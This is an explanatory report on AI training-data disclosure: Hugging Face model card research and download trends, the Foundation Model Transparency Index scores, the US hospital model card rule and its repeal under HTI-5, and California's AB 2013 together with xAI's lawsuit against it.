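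The researchers measured 31 such features, dropped the redundant ones and trained a program on the rest to tell popular models from unpopular ones. Given one of each, it would rank them correctly about 86% of the time. It relied partly on features unrelated to the card's text, such as model size and the number of files. These are again associations, but the importance of code examples suggests that developers want to know how to run a model, perhaps more than where its data came from.

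### What people download and what they read

Download records provide another way to test whether developers avoid models with undisclosed data. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, obtained Hugging Face's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025. Trained annotators recorded the details of 2,875 leading models, which accounted for about half of all downloads. Models that disclosed available training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025.

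The kinds of models people downloaded also changed, so the fall doesn't mean that developers came to prefer secrecy. In the earlier period, the popular models were mostly small tools for tasks such as classifying text. By 2025, people were downloading much larger models, including ones from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose developers shared the finished model but not the data. Someone who wanted the strongest free model often had to accept not knowing what it was trained on. Still, the fall shows that missing training data did not deter a large share of these fairly expert users, even on a site with more than two million alternatives.

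Downloads are an imperfect measure of choice. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day, because software often fetches the same model repeatedly. One widely used program, for example, downloads a small, outdated model whenever its developers test a change. Nobody reads a card before these automatic downloads, so the figures may understate how much cards matter to people who are choosing a model.

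Interviews can help explain those choices, though they also have limits. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) reports interviews about reuse and trust with people who had each contributed between 4 and 2,500 models to Hugging Face. The topics included a model's provenance, meaning whether an engineer can trace where it came from, and its hardware requirements. A developer has to know that a model will run on the available hardware before its provenance can make any difference.

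*Interactive Model Cards* (2022) studied less technical users, who used language models or other machine learning but had no degree-level training in the field, statistics or computer science. Each explored an ordinary model card while thinking aloud, then tried an interactive one. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), a later paper on automated documentation, participants understood the model's behaviour better with the interactive card. But, as in the laboratory experiments, the researchers gave participants the cards and paid them, here $125 for an hour.

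Hugging Face could measure this more directly by recording how far people scroll through a card before they download a model, and checking whether those who reach the training data section choose differently from those who don't.

### Cards written by AI

Some developers already use software to write part of the model card. Liang and colleagues found that 542 of the 639 environmental sections in their sample seemed to come from automated training tools, which inserted standard text and the model's emissions. This is sensible because the tool that trained the model could track its emissions. The same tool could also record which datasets it loaded and how often it sampled each one.

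A language model writing a card for someone else's system can use only what the developer has published or supplied. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) explores this approach, and *MetaGAI* provides a benchmark for testing it. Such a system could help by gathering facts scattered across papers and web pages. But it cannot determine which books were in an undisclosed dataset, and leaving that entry blank would be better than guessing.

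Automated writing could also make a card's length a weaker sign that somebody took trouble over it. Wu and colleagues linked longer cards with popularity and turned their findings into recommendations, which gives developers a reason to add text, and AI lets them do it with little effort. Liang and colleagues list ChatGPT among the tools for writing cards, as a way to brainstorm limitations. That might help a developer think of real problems, or it might produce warnings that would fit any model. Readers may not notice the difference, since the Manitoba volunteers trusted a system more after reading a longer account of much the same facts.

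### Disclosure by the leading companies

People who use ChatGPT or Claude usually reach them through the company's own service, so a card on Hugging Face is less relevant to them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a better guide to what those companies disclose. Twelve of its 100 indicators in 2025 concerned how a company acquired its training data, such as its main licensed sources. Another five concerned the data itself: its size, languages and subjects, whether outsiders could access it, and whether the description was detailed enough to reproduce it. Wan and colleagues gave these scores:

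| Company | How it acquired data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on the properties of their data. Only IBM named the licensed sources it used, although the press had reported many licensing deals by other companies. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that xAI and Midjourney shared no information about their data.

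Companies also scored poorly on data in 2023 and 2024. Overall scores rose sharply in 2024, but companies added little about data sources. They mostly disclosed more about computing power, usage policies and the human labour behind their data, and on labour several only clarified that they had used none. Because the indicators changed, these scores can't be compared exactly with those from 2025. A simpler sign of declining openness is that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

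Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, since the details could help the people suing them. That would explain low scores in general but not the gap between IBM and Mistral, which the researchers attribute mainly to each company's priorities. The scores cover the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, before California's law took effect, so they fairly represent what leading developers disclosed when disclosure was mostly voluntary.

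## The US rule on AI model cards in hospitals

Developers on Hugging Face decide how much to write in a model card. In January 2025, the US government began requiring similar cards for AI tools in hospitals, such as alerts that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The readers of these cards are trained professionals with strong reasons to care whether a tool works. In October 2026, the government decided to end the requirement, partly because it believed clinicians hardly used the cards.

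### The 31 source attributes

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, an agency within the US health department, issued the requirement. The office certifies software for electronic health records. Software makers don't have to seek certification, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some programs of Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to the law firm Mintz's summary, *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

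The office published the HTI-1 rule in January 2024 and gave software makers until the end of that year to comply. The rule covered what it called predictive decision support interventions. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines these as technology that supports decisions with models that "derive relationships from training or example data". Sepsis alerts and readmission risk scores are typical examples. Software makers had to document any such tool they supplied as part of a certified product.

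The documentation, which came to be known as a model card, consisted of 31 pieces of information called source attributes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule's removal, they covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performed, and how the maker would monitor it.

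Three of the 31 attributes described the training data directly. The maker had to state the criteria for including and excluding patients, how well the data represented different demographic groups, and how relevant it was to the setting where hospitals would use the tool. A related attribute covered whether the tool used inputs such as race, sex or age.

A hospital can compare these answers with its own patients, which it couldn't easily do with a list of data sources. For example, if a maker trained its sepsis tool on younger people in cities, a rural hospital whose patients are mostly over 70 would have good reason to test the tool before relying on it.

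These cards appeared inside the record software, unlike the summaries that AI companies post on their websites. Hospital staff could read them, but the rule didn't require software makers to publish them for patients, journalists or researchers. This also made it hard for outsiders to find out whether anyone read them.

### The office's case for removal

In December 2025, the office proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven more. One revision would abolish the source attributes and a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The office explained its reasons in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal.

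Software developers had reported that most clinicians "lack the time or technical background" to engage with the attributes during care. The office added that it had no publicly available evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened or edited an attribute, or that the cards had led a hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on its own patients. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals would find the information valuable when choosing tools.

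When the office adopted HTI-1, it also expected better information to lead hospitals to use more accurate tools, which it estimated would save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone. This estimate assumed that hospitals would read the cards, understand them and switch to better tools. By late 2025, the office had found no published research showing that the cards had improved how hospitals evaluated or used AI.

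Another complaint was that the rule applied to makers of certified record software but not to other companies selling similar AI. A hospital comparing the sepsis alert in its record system with one from a start-up might therefore get a full card only for the first. The office acknowledged that it lacked the legal power to treat all these companies alike. The complaint is fair, but extending the rule to more companies would address it as well as dropping the rule would.

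Finally, the office had reasons for the proposal besides whether the cards worked. Developers had told it that the requirements were burdensome and held back innovation. It also had political reasons, because President Trump had revoked two executive orders that the office had cited when it adopted HTI-1, and had issued another telling agencies to review rules that might hinder American leadership in AI.

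### Missing usage data

The office's statement about access is weak evidence, because a nurse who opens a card inside a hospital's record system leaves no public trace. Public evidence could be lacking even if thousands of people had read the cards.

How much the silence should count depends on how likely evidence was to appear if people did use the cards. Let *p* be the chance, before looking, that hospitals made real use of the cards, and *e* the chance that such use would have produced public evidence by then. If no evidence has appeared, then

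chance that hospitals used the cards = *p* × (1 − *e*) ÷ [*p* × (1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose *p* is 50%. If use had a 20% chance of producing public evidence, the lack of such evidence lowers the estimate only to 44%. If use had a 90% chance, the estimate falls to 9%. These figures are invented, but the first case is probably closer to the truth, because the cards had been in hospitals for less than a year and nobody had to report how often staff opened them.

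Software makers may have better information, since their systems can record what users do. In the same proposal, the office cites usage counts for a feature that helps clinicians reconcile a patient's medication lists. Customers of Epic, a large maker of record software, had used it to reconcile 66 million medications, according to test results for 2024. The office gives no such count for the source attributes, which the 2024 results came too early to include.

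The office based its claim about clinicians' time and training on an April 2025 letter from the trade association for makers of record software. The association's members had to bear the cost of the rule, and the cards had been in use for less than four months by then. The members may still be right, since they know how people use their products and few people read most other disclosures. But the office quoted no figures from the association.

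The American Medical Informatics Association, whose members include clinicians and researchers who work with health data, asked in its comments on the proposal what literature review or monitoring had led the office to its conclusion (AMIA, 2026). It also pointed out that software makers had already done most of the work needed to comply. It said there was too little evidence to tell whether the cards had made patients safer, and it wanted to keep the requirement until there was more.

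### What hospitals and doctors said they wanted

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, also opposed the change. In August 2022, his office began asking hospitals about racial bias in the commercial decision tools they used. The California Department of Justice (2026) told the federal government that many hospitals relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased. The hospitals generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, and said that vendors withheld important information as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from the data, but they did not report checking whether this affected bias.

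These answers show that hospitals lacked information they needed, but not that the cards supplied it. The inquiry began more than two years before the cards reached hospitals, and Bonta's letter doesn't date the answers. Any given before 2025 describe hospitals without cards, and any given later would be awkward for Bonta, because hospitals would still have lacked the information despite having the cards. Bonta also writes that providers stressed the importance of clear and comprehensive information from vendors, but he gives no example of a hospital that changed a decision after reading a card.

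One of Bonta's examples shows how much a reader might have to work out. Obermeyer and colleagues reported in Science in 2019 that a widely used tool was much less likely to recommend Black patients for extra care. The tool used past healthcare costs to measure medical need, and Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care. Training data with a representative mix of patients would not have solved this, and a card describing that mix might have reassured people. To spot the problem, a reader would have had to realise why it mattered that the tool predicted cost instead of illness.

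Bonta acknowledged that some providers might struggle to evaluate products using the cards, but argued that the government should improve the cards in that case. The letter also warned that providers could not make good use of inadequate or misleading cards. It cited a 2024 settlement between Texas and a healthcare AI developer over false claims about its products.

As further evidence of demand, the California Department of Justice cited the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. The coalition surveyed its members in March 2025 and received more than 150 responses, about 90% of which rated transparency in AI as important. This is weak evidence that hospitals use cards, because people who join such a coalition probably care about transparency more than most, some work for technology companies or universities, and calling something important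 takes little effort.

The coalition has also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente. This is better evidence of demand, because a health system has to spend staff time to adopt them. But Bonta's letter doesn't report who read those cards or what they did as a result. The cards also give some support to the case against a federal mandate, since they suggest that hospitals and vendors might produce cards without one.

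AMIA also cites an American Medical Association survey in which 78% of physicians said it would be useful to know how an AI tool's performance is monitored. The same share wanted clear explanations of how the tool reaches decisions, 72% wanted performance or validation data, and 70% wanted examples of its use. None of these figures concerns training data. The answers suggest that doctors care a great deal about how well a tool works, which they can learn more directly from test results than from a description of its data.

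### Clinicians and purchasing committees

The two sides were partly talking about different readers. The developers' claim was about clinicians during care, such as a doctor who must quickly decide whether to act on a sepsis alert. According to AMIA, the information is generally meant for people who evaluate AI for a whole health system. These evaluators ask current and prospective vendors for model cards when considering a tool, and can then advise clinicians on how to use it.

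The number of clinicians who read the cards is therefore a poor measure of the cards' effect. In a hospital with 2,000 clinicians, a committee of five might read the card for a sepsis tool and decide not to use the tool. The committee is equal in number to 0.25% of the clinicians, about the same as the share of software shoppers who opened a licence. Unlike those shoppers, the committee controls the entire purchase, so its decision affects every patient the tool would have assessed.

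The committee may not need to find another supplier. The office's rules distinguish between having a tool and activating it, so a hospital can keep its record software and leave a doubtful tool switched off. The hospital can therefore act on a disclosure more easily than someone who dislikes every chatbot's data practices.

Some hospitals probably did use the cards this way. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a governance guide for academic medical centres, describes a checklist that requires the source attributes before a centre adopts a clinical AI tool. It warns that a vendor who can't supply them is breaking the certification rules, which gave buyers a strong argument when asking for them. It also reports that several major centres adopted model cards for tools they built themselves.

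The guide recommends a practice but doesn't measure how many hospitals follow it. AMIA's statement that health systems request and review the cards is closer to evidence of use, but it includes no numbers or example of a rejected tool. Together, this evidence suggests that few clinicians opened the cards during care, while some committees read them before buying. Nobody in the dispute provided figures showing how often either happened.

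The assumption behind HTI-1 was largely about organisations choosing tools. The office mentioned administrators when it said it had no evidence that the cards were being accessed, but its only positive evidence against the cards concerned busy clinicians. The office could have kept the cards for purchasing staff and dropped the requirement to display them in the record software.

Clinicians may care that a model card exists even if they never open it. AMIA reports that its physician members would not trust an AI tool unless they could assess how the maker had trained it, though they might not always look. Some of the Manitoba volunteers also trusted a system more because a description was available. In a hospital, this trust could be reasonable if a competent committee has read the card, but it would be misplaced if everyone assumed someone else had read it.

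### The final rule

The office released the final version of HTI-5 on 26 October 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes it as much less sweeping than the proposal. The office removed 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, revised seven and left 39 unchanged (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). But it kept its position on model cards, and the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools both end on 28 December 2026.

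According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards, and some argued that the cards' real readers were governance, purchasing and safety teams. The office acknowledged the value of transparency but concluded that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The blog post doesn't say how rarely clinicians opened them.

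The government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion, and the cards account for only part of that. The EHR Association (2026), the trade group whose letter the office had cited, welcomed the final rule in general terms.

Hospitals still have legal reasons to want the information. Many decision tools fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's review, as Nonalgorithmic points out. Federal nondiscrimination law requires healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs. The California Department of Justice argues that identifying them will be much harder once software makers no longer have to provide the cards.

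Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large health system can probably insist on this, but smaller hospitals have less bargaining power. AMIA warned that software makers could charge extra for features they no longer have to provide.

What hospitals request and buy after December will be better evidence of demand than a survey. If many keep demanding training data descriptions and turn down tools that lack them, their purchasing staff evidently find the descriptions useful. If few do, the cards may have been of little help or vendors may have refused to provide the descriptions, so researchers would need to ask the hospitals why.

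## California's training data law and the xAI lawsuit

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires developers to post summaries of their training data on their own websites for the general public, whereas the hospital rule provided trained staff with model cards. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law three days before it took effect on 1 January 2026. Part of the dispute is now whether consumers can use such a summary.

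### The law's purpose and its twelve topics

The main argument for the bill was that Californians could not make informed purchases of AI products without knowing what data had gone into them. Shen and colleagues attribute this argument to the state Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee. The judiciary committee hoped that transparency would reduce bias and false answers, and ease problems with privacy and copyright. The California Labor Federation wanted workers to know about the data behind systems that might assess their performance or decide whether to hire them.

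Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) explains that the law covers systems released to Californians since 1 January 2022, including free ones, and any substantial update to them. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, a long extract from the first ruling in the case on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, lists the twelve topics a summary must address. The table groups these topics by the kind of answer they require.

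| Kind of answer | Topics |
|---|---|
| Description | The sources or owners of the datasets; how the datasets serve the system's purpose; the types of data points |
| Number | How many data points there are, in general ranges if the developer prefers |
| Dates | When the developer collected the data; when it first used the data |
| Yes or no | Whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent; whether the developer bought or licensed it; whether it includes personal information; whether it includes aggregate consumer information; whether the developer cleaned or modified it, and why; whether the developer used synthetic data |

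Half of the topics require little more than a yes or no answer. Six such answers could in theory sort AI systems into 64 groups, but if every leading developer answers yes to all six, the answers won't help a shopper tell their systems apart.

The list leaves out weights and doesn't expressly cover how well the system works or whether the training data overlapped with the tests used to score the model.

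### From "a description" to "a high-level summary"

After the bill was introduced in January 2024, legislators broadened it to cover personal information, consumer information, changes to datasets and dataset statistics. Opponents objected that the requirements were technically difficult, key terms were vague and trade secrets had too little protection. In response, legislators changed the bill to require "a high-level summary" of the data instead of "a description".

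The Senate's version allowed developers to give dataset sizes in ranges and added exemptions, including one for systems that operate aircraft. Opponents also argued that only high-risk AI should have to meet such a standard. Legislators instead limited the law to generative AI. The Labor Federation may therefore not have gotten everything it wanted, since a program that only scores job applicants may not count as generative.

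Shen and colleagues conclude that these compromises made the requirements vaguer. A developer can defend a document as a high-level summary even if it has too little detail to count as a description. Sokhansanj points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026) that the law doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be. In practice, the companies that wrote the first summaries have largely set the standard.

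### The statements from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI

All four companies have posted documents, but in different kinds of places, so a user who wants to compare them must first find each one. OpenAI's statement is in its help centre, Google's is on its transparency report site, and Anthropic's is on a site for trust and compliance documents. xAI's is in a document called the *xAI Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, and a Grok user could not tell from that title that it covers training data.

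OpenAI lists its data sources as publicly available data, data from partners, information that users and human trainers provide or generate, and synthetic data. Popular AI reports that xAI also names broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material. Someone choosing between ChatGPT and Grok would learn from these disclosures that both companies used public data and obtained data from others.

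Google's statement is more direct about copyright. Google says datasets "may include or reference" protected material, which it uses under licences or as the law allows, but readers can't tell whether a given dataset does. The statement also covers all of Google's generative AI, including advertising, Search, YouTube and Gemini, so a Gemini user can't tell which sentences apply to Gemini. OpenAI also describes its systems together, so its statement is little help to someone choosing between two OpenAI models.

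Google says some of its datasets include personal information and aggregate consumer information. OpenAI says it takes steps to "reduce the amount of personal information in our training datasets" and that users can opt out of having their data used for training. The opt-out is probably the most useful item in either statement because readers can act on it immediately, though doing so doesn't involve switching chatbots.

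OpenAI also says that it began collecting data around 2018. Users can infer little from that date about how current a model is. The end date would be more useful, because models tend to do worse on events after data collection ends.

Anthropic's statement is the most detailed of those Shen and colleagues examined. In it, Anthropic tries to address every topic on California's list and gives some information about how it acquires and processes data. But the researchers judge that none of the statements from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to lead companies to change how they train their models.

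These statements give most users little basis for choosing. Google's says that "some of the datasets" include personal information, so a person who wants a chatbot trained without it can't tell whether a particular Google service qualifies. OpenAI promises to reduce personal information, which implies that some remains, so switching to ChatGPT would not solve the problem. A person who values openness could prefer Anthropic for writing the fullest statement, but would be judging the company's documentation rather than its data.

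The law at least produced documents that might not otherwise exist. xAI had scored zero in both training data categories of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI describes its "high-level" and "limited" statement as a precaution that reveals none of its trade secrets.

### Matching a disclosure to a goal

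Shen and colleagues at Stanford use the term "specification gap" for the difference between what a law is supposed to achieve and what it requires companies to publish. To measure it, they divide disclosures into two levels. Level 1 is documentation of the dataset itself (1a), such as its sources, size and filtering, and of its supply chain (1b), such as who collected the data, under what licence, and what the people who labelled it earned. Level 2 is access to the data. A developer might let people check whether a particular document is in the dataset (2a, or membership access), release part of the data (2b), or release all of it (2c).

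They then list a range of goals and the least disclosure that could serve each. The table gives six of these goals, and the last column compares the disclosure for each with California's twelve topics.

| Goal | Least disclosure needed | Required by AB 2013? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a product that uses no personal data | 1a | Yes |
| Check whether a developer licensed its data | 1b | Yes |
| Choose a product whose developer paid data workers fairly | 1b | No |
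| Find out whether one's own name or likeness was in the data | 2a | No |
| Check whether test questions were in the data | 2a | No |
| Judge whether the data is representative | 2b or 2c | No |

To see what the levels mean in practice, take a woman who once wrote a public blog about her divorce and wants to know whether a chatbot learned from it. She could try the following:

1. She reads the developer's answer on personal information. "Some of the datasets" include it, so somebody's information is there, but not necessarily hers.
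2. She reads the list of sources. "Publicly available data" could include her blog. If the developer had named a public archive such as Common Crawl, she could look for the blog there, but the developer might have filtered it out before training.
3. She asks the chatbot about herself. If it knows nothing, that proves little, because a model can learn from a document without repeating it. If it repeats a sentence from the blog, that is suggestive but still not proof. Shen and colleagues cite research in which language models completed passages word for word although the passages were not in their training data.
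4. She submits a blog post to a membership service, which answers yes or no.

Only the last step could answer her question, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires it. Even then, the answer would depend on what counts as a match, since a search for exact wording would miss a paraphrase or translation of her post. She would also have to trust the developer's answer, because checking it requires access to the data. If the answer were yes, she would need privacy law to do anything about it, because AB 2013 gives her no right to have the post removed.

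Membership access is costly to provide and could expose details of how a company trains its models, so Shen and colleagues describe other methods that might give people evidence. An author could plant a unique phrase in a text before anyone collects it, then test whether a model has learned the phrase. A developer could commit to a fixed dataset before training and later prove mathematically that training used only that data. These methods are mostly still research topics, and the cryptographic ones have trouble with text that differs even slightly from the original.

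The list of goals may overstate in places how much documentation can tell a reader. It gives level 1 as the minimum disclosure for someone who wants to know whether to trust a system's predictions about people like them. But Shen and colleagues also point out that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. For example, a developer can compensate for an unrepresentative dataset by giving more weight to the groups it under-represents. A reader with the minimum disclosure could therefore still reach the wrong conclusion about whether to trust the predictions.

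### Enforcement

AB 2013, California's training data law, names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalties of its own. Enforcement would likely come through the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which the Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each undocumented system as one violation, a developer with ten would owe at most $25,000, but a court might count differently.

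An honest disclosure could cost a large company far more than that, because a detailed account of the copyrighted or personal data it used could help someone sue it under copyright or privacy law. Shen and colleagues therefore think some developers may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law.

Private parties can sue too, but only if the failure to disclose cost them money. A novelist may have lost money because a developer copied a book, but that loss comes from the copying, not from the failure to disclose it. A consumer would presumably have to show that a proper summary would have led to a different purchase. This would be hard to prove, and someone using a free chatbot has bought nothing. A successful plaintiff could get at most restitution or an order to comply.

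Popular AI reports that California's Justice Department requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty. In January 2026, however, Sokhansanj noted that the Attorney General had not issued guidance or begun enforcement. *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* (Weld, 2026) reports that in March, xAI complained to the judge that the state had not properly said whether it planned to act.

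Checking whether a summary is true would be harder than checking whether it exists. State agencies have few AI experts, and a model's answers aren't enough to show whether its summary is true. Agencies may have to rely on reports from workers, data vendors or competitors who know that a statement is false.

Shen and colleagues call the last of their three gaps the impact gap. A company can comply with the law without changing anything else, for instance by describing its sources as "publicly available online content". They recommend that a disclosure law have one clear goal, a common format and a single website where every company files its statement. AB 2013 has at least four goals and no common format or shared website. The researchers drew on statutes, company statements and earlier research on disclosure, but did not test whether anyone had used the California summaries.

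### What xAI says consumers want

xAI sued Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, in federal court on 29 December 2025. It made three claims: that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, that it forces the company to speak, and that it is too vague to follow. The usefulness of the summaries matters most to the second claim.

xAI told the court that consumers are "far more interested in evaluating how a model performs" than in technical details of its training data. The law doesn't require developers to report performance. The information it does require is useful only to people with technical expertise, the company argued, and the experts with most reason to read it work for competitors. As an alternative, xAI pointed to its own published test results, which cover matters such as political bias and how its models respond when someone asks for a wrong answer.

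This argument has some force, since direct tests usually reveal more than descriptions of the data. But another part of xAI's case undermines it. To show that its datasets are valuable secrets, xAI said that the differences between AI models depend largely on their unique training data. For example, it said, a legal AI developer that had collected briefs on common legal questions might outperform one that had not. A lawyer choosing between their products would have reason to ask which developer had collected the briefs. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California, told the appeals court that xAI itself had compared training data to ingredients at a hearing in February.

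California argues that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. The state also argues that these descriptions help people compare systems and work out where biases or limitations might come from. A general description can help consumers without helping rivals, but only on some points. Whether a company trains on users' conversations, for example, may matter a great deal to a customer and very little to a competitor. But the list of specialist sources that would help a lawyer comparing systems is also what xAI most wants to keep from its rivals.

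How strictly the state interprets its law therefore affects both arguments. Sokhansanj notes that if the Attorney General accepts statements as general as OpenAI's, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would reveal its secrets. But accepting them would make it harder for the state to argue that the summaries inform consumers.

### Why usefulness matters in law

The US Constitution's First Amendment limits the government's power both to make people speak and to silence them. Courts allow more regulation of commercial speech, such as advertising and product labels, and use several tests to decide whether a rule goes too far. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* says the choice of test will decide the case.

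| Test | Who favours it | What the state needs | Importance of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | xAI | A compelling interest and a rule that fits it tightly | Very high |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from the *Central Hudson* case | Judge Bernal, in his early ruling | A substantial interest that the rule directly advances, without going further than necessary | High |
| The *Zauderer* test | California and its supporters | Factual, uncontroversial information that is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome to provide | Low |

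Under intermediate scrutiny, the state must show that the law directly advances its interest. If that interest is informed purchasing, evidence that nobody can use the summaries would count heavily against the law. Under *Zauderer*, the law only has to be reasonably related to the state's interest, and the state might not need to show that anyone had made a better choice.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they give the public information about a product it might use, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. xAI doubted the summaries' value, but he wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make a useful evaluation of a model from information about its datasets.

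The judge gave the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data or scientific information. Longpre and colleagues' experiment with medical papers showed that such knowledge can be informative. But this consumer would need a summary that mentions medical data, and "publicly available data" doesn't reveal whether there is any.

The judge was also responding to the extreme suggestion that no consumer can use a summary, which one capable reader is enough to refute. He left open whether many people use summaries and choose better as a result. He wrote that further litigation might show that high-level summaries have "limited utility" for important consumer decisions, or that the law went further than necessary. He added that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a strong enough reason to compel speech. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI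 would win on this claim, but found that it had not shown that it was likely to.

He rejected the vagueness claim for similar reasons at this early stage. He thought the phrase "high-level summary" was not perfectly clear by itself, but that the list of topics after it made the duty clear enough. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he also criticised xAI in the order for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

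### The evidence about consumers

Neither side's main filings contain much evidence of how consumers behave. xAI submitted two written declarations to support its claim about who could use the information, and they also describe how it develops its models and protects its data. Apart from cases and laws, its motion lists five authorities, none of which is a consumer survey or experiment: a legislative analysis, an order from another lawsuit, a McKinsey article explaining generative AI, and two of xAI's own documents.

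California argues in its appeal brief that the required disclosures will help consumers decide whether to use a model "relative to other options on the market" (quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supports the state. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a summary of its own brief, the institute argues that transparency laws let users make informed decisions as consumers and as citizens.

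Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, which filed with 28 scholars and civil society groups, goes into more detail about who might care, mentioning people who ask chatbots for relationship advice, artists, parents, financial advisers and corporate buyers in regulated industries. These audiences are plausible, but the twelve topics serve some better than others. People worried about privacy would learn whether the data includes personal information. Artists would learn whether a developer bought or licensed any of its datasets, but not which artists it paid. Parents who want to avoid models trained on images of child abuse would need the datasets' names, so that they or a journalist could check them against published investigations.

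The group also cites research, including a 2026 paper by Alexander Erlei and colleagues on markets where buyers know less than sellers about an AI system. That paper concerns information about what systems can do, which fits xAI's emphasis on performance at least as well as it fits training data summaries. It also cites announcements by Microsoft and Google offering to protect customers against copyright claims. These offers suggest that business customers worry about the legal status of training data, but they also give those customers less reason to read a summary, since the seller has taken on some of the risk.

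Another brief connects training data more strongly to performance. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, filed it with AI researchers. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports their warning that undisclosed data can hide benchmark contamination, the overlap between training data and test questions. If consumers care mainly about performance, as xAI says, they need test scores they can trust. This is a good reason to disclose training data, but contamination isn't one of California's twelve topics. A developer might still mention it when describing how it cleaned the data.

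CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) also says that reporters and researchers use such reports to assess risks. It gives the example of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where removing dangerous material from the training data is probably the best safeguard and outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a developer has done so. This argument could hold even if few consumers read the summaries, but it requires the summaries to be detailed. O'Brien and colleagues found that developers who mentioned such filtering gave no precise details of it.

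Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Each company can count visits to its statement and measure how long they last. Researchers could give volunteers the four statements, ask them to pick the system that best suits a stated need, and compare their choices with those of people who had only tried the chatbots. If the case goes to trial under intermediate scrutiny, both sides would have good reason to produce such evidence.

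### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Its opening brief in May called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. In a later brief it argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect.

The court heard oral argument on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is difficult for the state because consumers might find almost any fact about a product useful, and the law's list of topics is not exhaustive. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November. The duty to post summaries remains in force while Judge Bernal's proceedings are on hold.

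The Ninth Circuit is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief, but the test it chooses could determine how much the evidence on consumers will matter. Strict scrutiny would endanger many disclosure laws, including other states' requirements for AI companies. Intermediate scrutiny would require California to defend the usefulness of the summaries it requires with evidence. Under the *Zauderer* test, the state could win even if no one has measured whether consumers read the summaries.

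## The EU training data summary and bills for copyright holders

California's lawmakers wanted to help people choose between AI systems, but the European Union's training data law is mainly for people with legal rights over the data. A publisher that suspects a company of copying its articles has more reason to read the EU summary than someone choosing a chatbot does. The summary could succeed even if hardly any ordinary people read it, as long as it contains facts that rights holders can use.

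### The duty and its purpose

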